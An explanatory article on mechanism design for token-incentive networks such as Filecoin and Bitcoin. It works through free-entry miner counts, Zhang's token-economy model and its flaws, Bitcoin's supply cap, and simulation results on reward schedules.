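# Mechanism design for token-incentive networks: how block rewards and service prices steer miners and users

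## What a protocol designer controls and what miners and users decide

A token-incentive network is an online service, such as file storage, wireless coverage, computation or payment processing, whose operators earn a currency that the network's own software issues. Bitcoin was the first such network to grow large, and engineers have since applied the idea to physical equipment. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges*, describe networks of hotspots, disks and sensors whose owners earn tokens for what they contribute and whose users pay tokens for what they consume. No company employs the owners or tells them where to put the equipment. The protocol designer is whoever writes or amends the rules, at first the founders and later often token holders by vote. The designer chooses how many tokens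 the software issues, who receives them and how the software computes any charges. Operators and users decide everything else, including whether to take part.

Filecoin, a network for storing files, is a typical example. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger of accounts and transactions. Many computers each keep a copy of the ledger, and participants add entries to it in batches called blocks. A token is one unit of the currency recorded on the ledger. Filecoin's token is FIL, which people trade for dollars on outside exchanges. Users, whom Filecoin calls clients, want their data kept safe, and miners, whom it calls storage providers, own the disks. The word "miner" comes from Bitcoin, but it fits anyone a network pays to supply work, storage, coverage or computation.

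According to Filecoin's documentation, a client and a provider first negotiate a deal's size, price, duration and collateral between themselves. The collateral is FIL that the provider locks up in advance. They then publish the deal on the ledger, and from then on the provider must submit daily cryptographic proofs that it still stores the data. If the proofs repeatedly fail to arrive, the software burns the collateral, permanently destroying those tokens.

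A Filecoin storage provider earns income from service prices and block rewards. The service price is what a client pays for a unit of storage. It matters whether the parties set it in FIL or in dollars, because the exchange rate moves a great deal. For block rewards, a lottery picks a few providers every 30 seconds to add blocks, and each one that succeeds receives FIL, according to Filecoin's *Block rewards* page. A provider's chance of winning grows with the storage it can prove it has, so it can earn rewards for capacity that no client has paid to use.

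### Who decides what

*Engineering Token Economy with System Modeling* (Zhang, 2019) describes a designer who is free to set the rules that update the ledger but takes no part in the economy those rules create. On Filecoin, the rules include a cap of 2 billion FIL, the schedule for issuing them, the size of the collateral and the penalty for a missed proof. A provider decides whether to buy disks, how many to buy, what to charge, and whether to sell or hold the FIL it earns. A client decides whether to use Filecoin or an ordinary cloud company.

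Trading on exchanges, rather than any one person or group, determines the dollar price of a token (*K* in the formulas below). Many of the traders neither store files nor supply disks. A designer can therefore promise miners a number of tokens but cannot guarantee what they will be worth in dollars.

Zhang compares block rewards to the venture capital that paid for cheap early rides on Uber. The comparison is sound, but a start-up's managers can move a subsidy from one city to another overnight, while a protocol designer has to write such a change into a formula beforehand or persuade the whole network to install new software.

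### The textbook problem

Economists call the study of how to choose such rules mechanism design. It starts from the fact that participants know things the designer does not. In a storage network, the designer doesn't know how much a client values keeping a file or what it costs a provider to store a terabyte. The designer chooses which messages or actions to allow and a rule that assigns an outcome (who gets what, who pays what) to every combination of them. This formulation goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, explains that comparing two mechanisms in this formulation means comparing the equilibria of the games they set up. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only their own choice.

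A good mechanism should be incentive compatible, meaning that each participant does best by following the intended behaviour. Hurwicz's stricter version requires that reporting private information truthfully be each participant's best choice whatever the others do. Participation should also be voluntary, so nobody should end up worse off for joining, and the money paid in should cover the money paid out.

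These requirements conflict, as a small example shows. Three villagers privately value a bridge at $50, $40 and $30, and it costs $100. Under a scheme that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out in the early 1970s, each villager reports a value, and the village builds the bridge if the reports add up to more than the cost. Each villager then pays the cost minus what the other two reported. A villager's report can affect whether the bridge is built but not the size of that villager's bill, so lying gains nothing. The bills are $30, $20 and $10, which total $60 and leave $40 of the cost uncovered.

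A network that prices its service well can face the same kind of shortfall. Nisan, in *Simple Tokenomics for a Proof-of-Stake Utility Token*, argues that a user should pay the marginal cost, the extra cost of serving one more request, because then users buy exactly when the service is worth more to them than it costs to provide. But if running the platform costs $100 plus $1 per transaction, ten transactions cost $110 and bring in only $10. Nisan would raise the missing $100 by minting (issuing new tokens). Existing holders then pay, because each of their tokens becomes a smaller share of the total. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, describes newly issued coins as a form of tax on holders.

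Nisan defends the arrangement by arguing that cheap service brings growth, which should raise the token's value enough to compensate the holders whose stakes were diluted. That may happen, but it depends on demand, and the mechanism does not guarantee it. Nisan calls the arrangement the least bad alternative and concedes that a platform may eventually have to charge more than marginal cost.

### What is different on a blockchain

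Minting loosens the budget constraint because a protocol that promises 1,000 tokens owes only those tokens, whatever their price, whereas a ministry that promises $100 must pay $100. The tokens' price depends partly on demand for the service, which depends on how many miners the reward has attracted. The value of the budget is therefore partly a result of the mechanism it funds.

A textbook mechanism starts from a list of participants, but on an open network anyone can create accounts at almost no cost. If the software paid every account equally, one person would have a reason to open a thousand. Posing as many participants to gain rewards or influence is called a Sybil attack. Networks usually defend against it by tying rewards and votes to something expensive: computation (proof of work), locked-up tokens (proof of stake) or, on Filecoin, disk space. Gans and Gandal (2019) note in *More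 (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain* that proof of work and proof of stake are, strictly speaking, controls on Sybil attacks, and that a network must still combine them with a method for agreeing on the ledger.

Making rewards proportional to capacity defends against false identities, but it limits what a designer can do. A miner with 100 terabytes earns the same from one account as from a hundred accounts of one terabyte each. If the designer tried to favour small miners by paying each account the square root of its capacity in terabytes, the single account would earn 10 and the hundred accounts would earn 100 in total. The large miner would therefore split its capacity across accounts, and small miners would lose their advantage. Proportional rewards also require reliable measurement of capacity. Filecoin requires proof that each stored copy is distinct, since otherwise a miner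 could use one copy to back any number of claims. False identities are also useful on the demand side, where a miner can pose as its own customer.

Another difference is that miners carry out the rule themselves. An auction house follows the rules of its own auction, or a court can make it do so. On a blockchain, the miner who adds a block picks its transactions. Roughgarden (2021) points out in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* that the miner can depart from the intended selection, include fake transactions at no cost, and make private deals with users off-chain.

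Miners can break some well-regarded mechanisms by adding fake bids. Take an auction for two places in a block in which both winners pay the highest losing bid. Economists like this design because bidders have no reason to bid less than a place is worth to them. With bids of $10, $8 and $3, the winners pay $3 each and the miner collects $6. If the miner adds a fake bid of $7.90, the winners pay $7.90 each and the miner collects $15.80. *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) treats this problem as basic. In its model, the miners and the blockchain's code together make up the auctioneer, and only the code is bound to follow the auction's rules.

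*Dynamic Posted-Price Mechanisms for the Blockchain Transaction Fee Market* (2021) distinguishes between calculating payments and selecting transactions. Once a block's contents are fixed, the software computes who pays what, and no miner can alter the amounts. But miners cannot make a binding promise about which transactions they will select. Nisan concludes from this kind of problem that a designer needs finely tuned incentives only where operators have leeway to deviate without other operators catching them, and that elsewhere a flat payment for staying in business is enough. Everyone can see when a storage proof is missing, so a penalty deals with it. Miners have leeway in selecting transactions because the ledger typically doesn't record the bids they pass over.

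Finally, the rules can change, and an analysis that treats them as fixed leaves out the lobbying over those changes. A hard fork is a coordinated switch by the network's computers to a new version of the software that is incompatible with the old one. Roughgarden counts roughly a dozen hard forks between May 2015 and August 2021 on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as payments. Bitcoin's community is known for opposing major changes. A provider who buys disks in the hope of five years of rewards is betting that the rules will stay the same, or that it will have some say in how they change.

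### Two meanings of "mechanism"

Engineers who build these networks use the word "mechanism" differently from economists. They mean a state-update rule, a function *f* that takes the ledger's present state *x* and an action *u* and returns the next state, *f*(*x*, *u*). If a provider's account holds 40 FIL and the provider adds a valid block worth 10 FIL, the function returns a ledger on which the account holds 50 FIL. The function doesn't describe whether anyone will want to add a block. A mechanism in the economist's sense also includes the players, what each of them knows and wants, and some notion of equilibrium.

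The distinction matters because code can work exactly as specified and still lead to bad economic outcomes. For example, the disks can fill up with junk even if every update is valid.

Zhang prefers the engineer's approach, arguing that real markets are full of shocks and irrational behaviour that equilibrium analysis leaves out. This approach aims to find rules that preserve the network's goals however people behave. It works for some goals, such as Filecoin's ceiling of 2 billion FIL, which holds whatever anyone does because only the code can create tokens. Storage capacity and service prices depend on purchases that no ledger can force people to make, so Zhang uses simulation for these and leaves proof to later work.

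The engineer's view does help sort reward rules. An open-loop schedule is fixed in advance and does not depend on how the network is doing. Bitcoin's block subsidy, the newly issued part of its block reward, follows such a schedule and halves roughly every four years. A closed-loop rule responds to a measured quantity, the target measure. Bitcoin also has a closed-loop rule, which adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle that miners compete to solve by guessing. After every 2,016 blocks, the software multiplies the probability that a guess succeeds by the average time per block divided by ten minutes (within limits of a quarter and four). If blocks have been arriving every eight minutes, the probability falls to 80% of what it was, and a block then takes 25% more guesses on average. This feedback keeps blocks close to ten minutes apart, so the subsidy halves at roughly regular intervals even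 though its schedule is set in numbers of blocks.

Filecoin uses both kinds of rule for the reward itself. Its software releases 330 million FIL on a schedule with a six-year half-life, and up to another 770 million only as the network's storage capacity grows. A closed-loop rule like the second can react to events its designer did not foresee, but only through what the ledger can measure. Miners can also read the formula and plan around it.

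### Price taking, free entry and the 500 miners

Most models that predict how many miners a reward will attract assume that miners are price takers. Each miner treats the token price, the service price and the total reward as given, because its own effect on them is negligible. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (Kılıç and Akar, 2026), a study of Bitcoin, makes this assumption by giving every miner a negligible share of the network's computing power, which is untrue of a miner large enough to affect the total. Most models also assume free entry. Anyone may start mining, so newcomers arrive as long as they expect a profit and stop when the expected profit reaches zero. Miners still earn income at zero profit, because cost includes what their equipment and money could have earned elsewhere.

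Let the network issue *R* tokens a week, let users pay *F* dollars a week in fees, and let each of *N* identical miners bear a weekly cost of *c* dollars. A miner expects an equal share of the revenue, (*KR* + *F*)/*N*. Entry stops when that share equals *c*, so

*N* = (*KR* + *F*) / *c*.

Gans and Gandal use this condition with the reward alone and note that fees can be added. *Stabilizing Congestion in Decentralized Record-Keepers* (2020) contains an equation of the same form for a network whose miners work in pools. With a weekly reward of 1,000 tokens at $2 each, fees of $500 and a cost of $5 per miner, revenue is $2,500 and the network supports 500 miners. Halving the reward reduces revenue to $1,500, which supports 300 miners. The number of miners falls by 40% rather than 50% because fees stay the same.

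| Weekly reward | Token price | Weekly fees | Weekly revenue | Miners at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | $2 | $500 | $2,500 | 500 |
| 500 tokens | $2 | $500 | $1,500 | 300 |
| 500 tokens | $4 | $500 | $2,500 | 500 |
| 500 tokens | $1 | $500 | $1,000 | 200 |
| 500 tokens | $2 | $300 | $1,300 | 260 |

The answer of 300 depends most on the token price staying at $2. After the halving, miners have fewer new tokens to sell each week, which might push the price up, and at $4 the network would lose no miners. But a network that has lost two fifths of its miners may be worse, and if the price falls to $1, only 200 miners remain. The formula takes *K* as an input, so it can't predict which of these will happen. Miners also have to guess, because Filecoin pays out three quarters of each block reward in instalments over 180 days, so a provider's income depends on prices months ahead.

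The token price does not affect how many miners a network can support if their only cost is the interest lost on locked tokens. At 0.1% a week, a miner with 2,500 locked tokens loses 2.5 tokens a week, worth $5 when the token is at $2 and $10 when it is at $4. The reward doubles in value along with the cost, so 1,000 tokens a week support 400 such miners at any price, ignoring fees. Gans and Gandal derive this result for proof of stake. Filecoin's providers lock up tokens but also pay for disks and electricity in ordinary money, so the token price affects how many of them the network can support, but less than it would if all their costs were in ordinary money.

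The figure of 300 also assumes that fees hold steady, though users may leave if the service gets worse, and that all miners have the same costs. Budish points out that the condition still holds when costs differ, except that only the last miner to enter earns zero profit. Suppose the cheapest miner has a cost of one cent a week, the next two cents, and so on up to $5 for the five-hundredth. The network again starts with 500 miners, but it keeps about 387 after the halving, because the miners with the highest costs leave and the rest can cover their costs with less revenue.

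Even with identical miners, the network might take a long time to settle at 300. Kılıç and Akar separate operating costs, such as electricity, which a miner can avoid by switching off, from the capital cost of owning the machine, which remains. Suppose $2 of the $5 is for electricity and $3 is for hardware that the miner has already bought and can't resell. In the week after the halving, the 500 miners earn $3 each, which is less than their full cost but more than their electricity bill. All 500 therefore keep running, and the number falls only as machines wear out and their owners don't replace them.

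## A general model of a token economy, equation by equation

The free-entry condition gives the number of miners at which a network settles, but it takes the token price as an input and doesn't describe how the network reaches that number. Zhang proposes a fuller model that describes the network's state as a list of numbers and uses a set of equations to calculate each week's list from the previous week's. Zhang meant the model for any network that pays miners in its own token for a useful service. Whoever applies it chooses the unit of service, such as a gigabyte stored for a month.

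### Two assumptions and an omission

The model assumes that all miners are identical and each supply one unit of service, and that all users are identical and each want one unit. It also assumes perfect competition. The service is a commodity, so users don't care who supplies it, and miners and users are price takers.

Zhang treats a large miner as a bundle of unit miners. This works for counting capacity, but it can misdescribe behaviour. Suppose 120 users want service, miners offer 100 units, and one company owns 40 of them. The model sets the service price at demand divided by supply, which is 1.2 tokens. If the company switches off 10 of its units, the price rises to 1.33 tokens. Whether that pays depends on the company's costs, but the model leaves out the option because it treats the company as 40 separate owners, none of whom would switch off a unit to raise the price.

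The model leaves out who holds the tokens. Zhang sketches three pools of tokens, held by miners, users and the market that trades between them, but then drops them, arguing that the token price in an efficient market already reflects trading volume and liquidity. This justification is weak because, although an efficient price reflects how many tokens miners are about to sell, anyone calculating that price still needs to know the number. In Zhang's model, the token price is the same whether miners sell everything they earn or hoard it all.

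Other models include participants' holdings. Sadykhov, Goodell and Treleaven (2026), in *Methodology for Modelling Token Economies and Performing Event Impact Analysis with DeTEcT*, divide participants into groups and track the tokens that flow between them. The flow between two groups is a rate multiplied by both groups' holdings and divided by the total supply. If users hold 600 of 1,000 tokens, miners hold 400 and the rate is 0.1 in the miners' favour, 24 tokens move to the miners in one period. For Bitcoin, they search for the rates that would turn the wealth distribution at one date into the distribution at a later date. Their equation can therefore describe where tokens went, but it contains no service price or mining profit that might explain those movements.

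### The equations

Supply, *S*, is the number of units miners offer, and demand, *D*, is the number users want. Each week some units arrive and a constant number leave:

*S*(*t*) = *S*(*t* − 1) + Δ*S*(*t*) − *X*

*D*(*t*) = *D*(*t* − 1) + Δ*D*(*t*) − *Y*

The arrivals Δ*S* and Δ*D* are random draws from Poisson distributions, the standard description of how many independent events happen in a fixed time. With a mean of 12, about seven weeks in ten bring between 9 and 15 arrivals. The means themselves change. Mean arrivals of supply, *m*, rise in proportion to miners' profitability, *R*, and mean arrivals of demand, *n*, fall in proportion to the service price, *P*:

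*m*(*t*) = *m*(*t* − 1) × *R*(*t*) / *R*(*t* − 1)

*n*(*t*) = *n*(*t* − 1) × *P*(*t* − 1) / *P*(*t*)

(Zhang uses *B* for the weekly reward, which was *R* in the free-entry formula, and uses *R* for profitability.) Taken literally, these two rules are circular, because this week's price depends on this week's arrivals, which depend on this week's price. They are not circular if each week's arrivals respond to the means calculated at the end of the previous week.

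The service price is demand divided by supply, and the quantity traded is the smaller of the two:

*P* = *D* / *S*, *Q* = min(*D*, *S*)

The block reward, *B*, is drawn from a pool of unissued tokens, *W*. In Zhang's general version it equals *εGW*, where *ε* is a constant and *G* is the latest growth ratio of a target measure, so that *G* is 1.1 after a rise of 10%. Holding *G* at 1 gives an open-loop schedule that pays out the same fraction of the remaining pool every week. Zhang's baseline pool of 10 million tokens pays 26,624 in the first week, and the payment halves every 260 weeks. The closed-loop version, which lets *G* vary, responds only weakly to growth. A network with no growth still receives the full open-loop fraction, and a 10% fall in the target measure reduces the week's reward by 10%.

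The cost of supplying one unit, *C*, is in dollars. It is a weighted average of last week's cost and a random draw, so it wanders around a long-run level. Zhang then calculates how many tokens miners earn for each dollar they spend:

*V* = (*PQ* + *B*) / (*CQ*)

The inverse, 1/*V*, is in dollars per token, and Zhang calls it the token's intrinsic value. The market price of the token, *K*, is a mix of this and a speculative value, *U*, with a weight *g* between 0 and 1:

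*K* = *g* / *V* + (1 − *g*)*U*

Zhang describes *U* in words, as a naive projection of recent price movements. Finally, profitability is the tokens earned per dollar multiplied by what a token is worth:

*R* = *VK*

An *R* of 1 means that miners just recover their costs.

### One week in numbers

Suppose supply was 96 units last week and demand was 120. New supply and new demand each average 12 units a week, and 10 units leave each side every week. This week, 14 units of supply and 10 of demand arrive. The reward pool holds 40,000 tokens and pays out 0.2% of its remaining balance. Speculation and intrinsic value have equal weight, so *g* is 0.5.

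| Quantity | Last week | This week | This week's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply, *S* | 96 | 100 | 96 + 14 − 10 |
| Demand, *D* | 120 | 120 | 120 + 10 − 10 |
| Service price, *P* (tokens) | 1.25 | 1.20 | 120 / 100 |
| Units traded, *Q* | 96 | 100 | smaller of 120 and 100 |
| Block reward, *B* (tokens) | 80 | 80 | 0.2% of 40,000 |
| Unit cost, *C* | $0.52 | $0.50 | random |
| Tokens per dollar spent, *V* | 4.0 | 4.0 | (120 + 80) / 50 |
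| Intrinsic value, 1/*V* | $0.25 | $0.25 | 1 / 4 |
| Speculative value, *U* | $0.55 | $0.75 | invented |
| Token price, *K* | $0.40 | $0.50 | half of each value |
| Profitability, *R* | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4 × 0.50 |

Miners collect 200 tokens worth $100 and spend $50. At the end of the week, mean supply arrivals rise from 12 to 12 × 2.0/1.6 = 15, and mean demand arrivals rise from 12 to 12 × 1.25/1.20 = 12.5. Tokens earned per dollar are unchanged, so profitability improves only because speculators value the token 20 cents more highly than the week before.

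Users paid 120 tokens in fees, the same number as the units they wanted. Total fees always equal demand numerically when supply is short, because *PQ* is then (*D*/*S*) × *S* = *D*. An extra miner takes a share of this total without increasing it, as in the free-entry condition.

When supply exceeds demand, the equations can overstate miners' returns. With 200 units on offer and 120 wanted, the price is 0.6 tokens and miners collect 72 tokens in fees and 80 in rewards. The model divides this total by the cost of the 120 units sold, which gives 2.53 tokens per dollar. If the 80 idle units cost as much to run as the units sold, as empty disks might, the true return is 1.52 tokens per dollar.

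### Without speculation, the subsidy does not affect profitability

Substituting the formula for the token price into the formula for profitability gives

*R* = *V* × (*g*/*V* + (1 − *g*)*U*) = *g* + (1 − *g*)*UV*.

Without speculation, *g* and *R* are both 1, whatever the block reward. Doubling the reward in the example to 160 tokens would raise miners' income from 200 tokens to 280, but the token price would fall from 25 cents to 17.9 cents, so the income would still be worth $50. Likewise, miners would be no better off if users paid ten times as much in fees.

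This odd result comes from the definition of intrinsic value. Zhang describes 1/*V* as the value of the service behind each token, but the formula divides miners' costs by the tokens they receive, so 1/*V* is the cost of producing a token. The two are equal only if the service is worth exactly what it costs. Free entry also makes revenue equal cost, as miners join or leave, but here the equality holds by definition.

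With speculation, the effect of the subsidy depends entirely on *U*, the value speculators place on a token. Doubling the reward in the example raises profitability from 2.0 to 2.6 if speculators still value the token at 75 cents. If the extra issuance lowers their valuation to 54 cents, profitability stays at 2.0. The formula also implies that miners profit only when *U* is greater than 1/*V*, the cost of producing a token. So a reward schedule chosen with this model depends mostly on what the designer assumes about speculators.

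### Entry has no break-even point

The rule for arrivals multiplies last week's mean by the change in profitability. Over several weeks the intermediate terms cancel. After three weeks, for example, the mean is

*m*(3) = *m*(0) × (*R*(1)/*R*(0)) × (*R*(2)/*R*(1)) × (*R*(3)/*R*(2)) = *m*(0) × *R*(3)/*R*(0),

and in general *m*(*t*) = *m*(0) × *R*(*t*)/*R*(0). Past profits and losses drop out, and entry depends only on how profitable mining is now compared with the start.

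The profitability at which supply stops changing depends on the modeller's starting numbers, whereas under free entry it would be the zero-profit point, where *R* is 1. In the example, 12 arrivals at a profitability of 1.6 means 7.5 arrivals for each unit of profitability. Ten units leave every week, so supply shrinks on average whenever *R* is below 1.33, and miners would gradually abandon the network even while earning $1.30 on every dollar of cost. If the modeller had started with 20 arrivals instead of 12, the threshold would be 0.8, and supply would keep growing on average even while miners lost up to 20 cents on the dollar.

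Assuming constant departures causes a related problem. Zhang argues that the assumption loses little, since a unit that leaves a growing network can count as leaving and immediately coming back. This argument works for growth but not for a collapse, because no more than 10 of the example's 100 units can leave in a week, however bad business gets. Profitability also can't fall below *g*, so an average of 3.75 new units a week would still arrive even if speculators decided the token was worthless. Real miners may also leave slowly, but their pace depends on their electricity bills and how long their machines last.

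### Which price users respond to

Zhang states in the second assumption that users respond to the price of service "denominated in fiat currency", meaning ordinary money such as dollars, but the demand equation uses *P*, which is in tokens. The formula for *V* adds *PQ* to the block reward, which makes sense only if both are in tokens, and Zhang measures the volatility of the dollar price by a separate quantity, *P* × *K*. The usage isn't consistent, though, because elsewhere the thesis labels a chart of *P* as a price in fiat currency.

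The pricing rule has the same problem. When supply equals demand, *D*/*S* is 1, so the price is one token per unit whether a token is worth a cent or $100. Zhang writes the rule as a proportion, which allows for a scaling constant, but a constant can't adjust when the token's price changes.

The choice can reverse the direction in which demand moves. In the example the service price fell from 1.25 to 1.20 tokens, so the model raised mean arrivals of demand from 12 to 12.5. But the token price rose from 40 to 50 cents, and in dollars the service went from 50 cents to 60 cents. A rule that followed Zhang's stated assumption would be

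*n*(*t*) = *n*(*t* − 1) × *P*(*t* − 1)*K*(*t* − 1) / (*P*(*t*)*K*(*t*)),

and it would reduce mean arrivals to 10. Zhang describes a virtuous circle in which a higher token price attracts miners, extra supply lowers the service price, and the lower price brings in users. With the corrected rule, that works only if the service price in tokens falls by more than the token price rises.

Perepelitsa (2026), in *Proof-of-Stake Dynamics*, makes the opposite choice in a model of Ethereum. Users there spend a roughly fixed number of dollars on transactions, so they need fewer tokens when the token price rises. The model also includes token holdings and uses them to derive the price, which equals the dollars coming in to buy tokens divided by the number of tokens that holders sell. With Perepelitsa's starting figures, the price is about $864, and users burn about 100,000 tokens a month in fees, the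 same number the network issues. If the inflow of dollars then rises permanently by half, the price jumps to about $1,296 and the monthly burn drops to about 67,000 tokens. Issuance now exceeds burning, so the supply grows and the price gradually falls to about $577, below its starting level. Perepelitsa estimates that this decline has a half-life of about 46 years. Zhang's model can't produce this sequence because its token price doesn't depend on how many tokens people hold.

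### A quantity the rules do guarantee

All the results so far depend on how miners, users and speculators behave. The number of bitcoins does not, as Zargham, Zhang and Preciado (2018) proved in *A State-Space Modeling Framework for Engineering Blockchain-Enabled Economic Systems*. Let *x*(*k*) be the list of all account balances at block *k*. The next block changes it to

*x*(*k* + 1) = *Ax*(*k*) + *Eu*(*k*) + *μ*(*k*)*v*(*k*).

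The matrix *A* copies the old balances and adds a zero for each new account. The list *u* contains the amounts people transfer, and each column of *E* represents one transfer, with a −1 for the sender and a +1 for the recipient. The scheduled subsidy is *μ*, and *v* lists each miner's share of it.

To get the total number of coins, *y*, add up the entries on each side. Adding zeros doesn't change a total. Every transfer, including a fee that a user pays to a miner, subtracts and adds the same amount, so the middle term sums to zero. The shares in *v* sum to 1, so the last term contributes *μ*(*k*). Therefore

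*y*(*k* + 1) = *y*(*k*) + *μ*(*k*).

The ledger starts empty, so the total after *k* blocks is the sum of the first *k* subsidies, regardless of who paid whom, how much or why.

The schedule pays 50 bitcoins a block for the first 210,000 blocks, then halves the subsidy every 210,000 blocks. The subsidies 50, 25, 12.5 and so on sum to 100, and multiplying by 210,000 gives a limit of 21 million bitcoins. The software rounds each subsidy down to a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin, so the payments stop after 33 stages and the exact limit is 20,999,999.9769. Zargham and colleagues state this total correctly, but their printed formula for the subsidy starts one halving too late, at 25 bitcoins, and would give about half that total.

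The proof doesn't use the rule that accounts can't spend more than they hold, but the result would mean little without it. If balances could go negative, one account could owe a million coins while another spent a million extra, and the total would still match the schedule.

One way Bitcoin departs from the theorem is that miners may claim less than the full subsidy. Lopp's *How is the 21 Million Bitcoin Cap Defined and Enforced?* explains that the computers on the network check only that a block doesn't create more than the subsidy allows. Bitcoin Wiki's *Controlled supply* lists a block whose miner claimed one hundred-millionth of a bitcoin too little, and another whose miner lost the entire subsidy of 12.5 bitcoins. The schedule is therefore an upper limit, and the same proof establishes it if the shares in *v* sum to at most 1.

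The theorem also measures time in blocks rather than days. At ten minutes each, 210,000 blocks take 1,458 days, but by the dates in Bitcoin Wiki, the second stage lasted only 1,319 days, from November 2012 to July 2016. Blocks came early because miners kept adding computing power, and the difficulty rule corrects for this only afterwards. Miners can therefore affect how many coins exist on a given date, although they can't change the number at a given block.

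The software must also do what the equations describe. In August 2010, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*, someone made a transaction that created more than 184 billion bitcoins. Its outputs were so large that their sum exceeded what the program could store, and the check on the total failed to catch it. Developers published a fix within five hours, and the chain without the transaction later overtook the one that contained it. Zargham and colleagues use real numbers, which can't overflow, so their proof doesn't cover this kind of fault. It also doesn't protect the limit against the people who run the software. Lopp notes that anyone can change the limit their own computer enforces, though the change matters only if others adopt it.

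### Guaranteed quantities and influenced ones

Zargham and colleagues generalise from Bitcoin's supply. They call a property invariant if no legal action, in any legal state, can change it. A designer can prove invariance by checking each function in the code, without knowing people's motives. They also define a stronger rule, under which every legal action moves the network a fixed proportion of the way towards a target, so it recovers from disturbances.

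That second condition is hard to meet for anything outside the ledger. Suppose the target is 1,000 units of storage and the network has 900. A miner who unplugs a disk widens the gap. Even an ordinary transfer of tokens fails the condition, because it leaves the gap unchanged. The code can burn the collateral of a miner who leaves, but this makes leaving expensive without preventing it. Zargham and colleagues concede that limiting actions may not always be enough to secure a desired property without considering individual incentives.

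In Zhang's model, the designer can guarantee that total rewards never exceed the initial pool by writing code that never pays out more than the pool still holds. The reward affects supply, demand, the service price and profitability, but so do other factors. The protocol has no control over unit costs, and it influences speculative value only through traders' reactions to its rules.

A closed-loop reward gives the network more influence over miners but makes the token supply less predictable. The supply ceiling still holds, but miners' actions determine how quickly the network approaches it. If Filecoin's storage capacity doesn't grow enough, for example, the network will never mint some of the tokens tied to that growth.

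## What simulations of token economies found and what they can support

The general model has too many interacting and partly random quantities to solve by hand, so Zhang simulated it with a tool called cadCAD. Each run covered 1,040 weeks, or 20 years. Because arrivals, costs and speculation all involve chance, a single run shows only one possible history. Zhang therefore ran each version of the model 100 times with new random draws and averaged the results, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation.

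The baseline version uses Zhang's open-loop schedule, which has a half-life of 260 weeks. Zhang judged the results by whether use of the service (*Q*) grew, whether the token's "intrinsic value" (1/*V*, actually its production cost) grew, and whether the dollar price of the service stayed steady.

In the baseline, 1/*V* rose quickly at first and then more slowly, while the token price kept climbing. The average token price was about 20 times the average 1/*V*. Intrinsic value can contribute at most 1/*V* to the price, so speculation accounted for at least 95% of the average price. The results therefore depend heavily on how Zhang simulated speculators.

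### A token price that usually rises

In the baseline, the token price has a 55% chance of rising at each step. Zhang repeated the simulation with chances of 58% and 52%. Use of the service grew 133-fold on average at 58% and 60-fold at 52%. At 58%, the service's dollar price was also higher and much less steady than in the baseline. It averaged $10.24, with a standard deviation of about $17 (variance 283.96), while the baseline price averaged $3.55, with a standard deviation of about $3 (variance 10.43). At 52%, the standard deviation was only 42 cents (variance 0.176).

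Zhang concludes that consistent speculation can be a great way to start a network. This is partly sound, since free entry also predicts that a higher token price attracts miners. But all three settings assume a boom and differ only in its size. Over 1,040 weeks, a 52% chance of a rise each week means about 42 more rises than falls, 55% means 104 and 58% means 166. If each move were 2%, a figure used here only for illustration, the price in a typical run would end at about 2.3, 7.8 or 27 times its starting level. Zhang didn't test a price that falls more often than it rises, or one that booms and then crashes. The experiments show that miners in the model respond to 20 years of rising prices, which the equation for arrivals already guarantees.

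The rest of the argument, the virtuous circle described earlier, depends on users responding to the price in tokens. The service did become cheaper in tokens than it would otherwise have been, but in dollars it was almost three times as expensive at 58% as in the baseline. If the demand equation used the dollar price, the average prices from the two experiments imply that new demand at 58% would fall to roughly a third of its baseline level, and many of the extra miners might have had no users to serve.

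Averages can also mislead. If 99 networks grow 10-fold and one grows 12,310-fold, average growth is 133-fold. Zhang similarly warns that a good average across runs doesn't guarantee that any particular network will succeed.

### A reward that tracks 1/*V*

Zhang also tried a closed-loop rule meant to support 1/*V* by paying out more when it falls. Each week, the share of the remaining pool that the network pays out changes in proportion to *V*:

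*B*(*t*)/*W*(*t*) = (*V*(*t*)/*V*(*t* − 1)) × *B*(*t* − 1)/*W*(*t* − 1)

If 1/*V* falls by half, *V* doubles and so does the share. With this rule, 1/*V* reached each of Zhang's milestones sooner:

| Level of 1/*V* | Fixed schedule | Closed-loop rule | Weeks gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | week 28 | week 9 | 19 |
| 0.75 | week 177 | week 125 | 52 |
| 1.00 | week 529 | week 504 | 25 |

By the end of the 20 years, 1/*V* was not much higher than under the fixed schedule.

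Issuing more tokens lowers 1/*V* and issuing fewer raises it, even if nobody changes their behaviour. The rule issues more tokens when 1/*V* has fallen and fewer when it has risen, so it amplifies these changes, whereas a controller meant to steady 1/*V* would issue fewer tokens after a fall and more after a rise.

In the earlier example, miners spend $50, users pay 120 tokens in fees and the reward is 80 tokens, so 1/*V* is 25 cents. Suppose miners' costs rise by 10% to $55 and nothing else changes. With a fixed reward, 1/*V* also rises by 10%, to 27.5 cents. Under the closed-loop rule, that rise cuts the reward, which raises 1/*V* again, and so on. If the pool is large enough to treat as constant, the reward settles at about 68.6 tokens and 1/*V* at about 29.2 cents, 16.7% above its original value. A 10% fall in costs would lower 1/*V* by 16.7%.

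The size of this effect depends on how much of miners' income comes from the reward. If the reward makes up a share *s* of the tokens they earn, the rule multiplies the effect of a change in costs by 1/(1 − *s*). In the example, *s* is 40%, which gives a multiplier of 1.67. At 90%, it would be 10. The reward's share is likely to be largest at the start, when the reward is at its highest and few people use the service. The gain should therefore be large early on and fade as fees make up more of miners' income, which is the pattern Zhang found.

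Zhang didn't replay the baseline's supply, demand and costs with only the reward changed, which would have shown how much of the gain is arithmetic. The evidence for the rule consists of 1/*V* and the rewards themselves. Without figures for growth in use, there is no reason to credit the rule with a better network. The rule can also hurt miners when they most need help. If speculators value a token at 75 cents, as they did in the worked example, the rise in costs lowers profitability from 2.0 to 1.86 with a fixed reward, and to 1.79 under the closed-loop rule.

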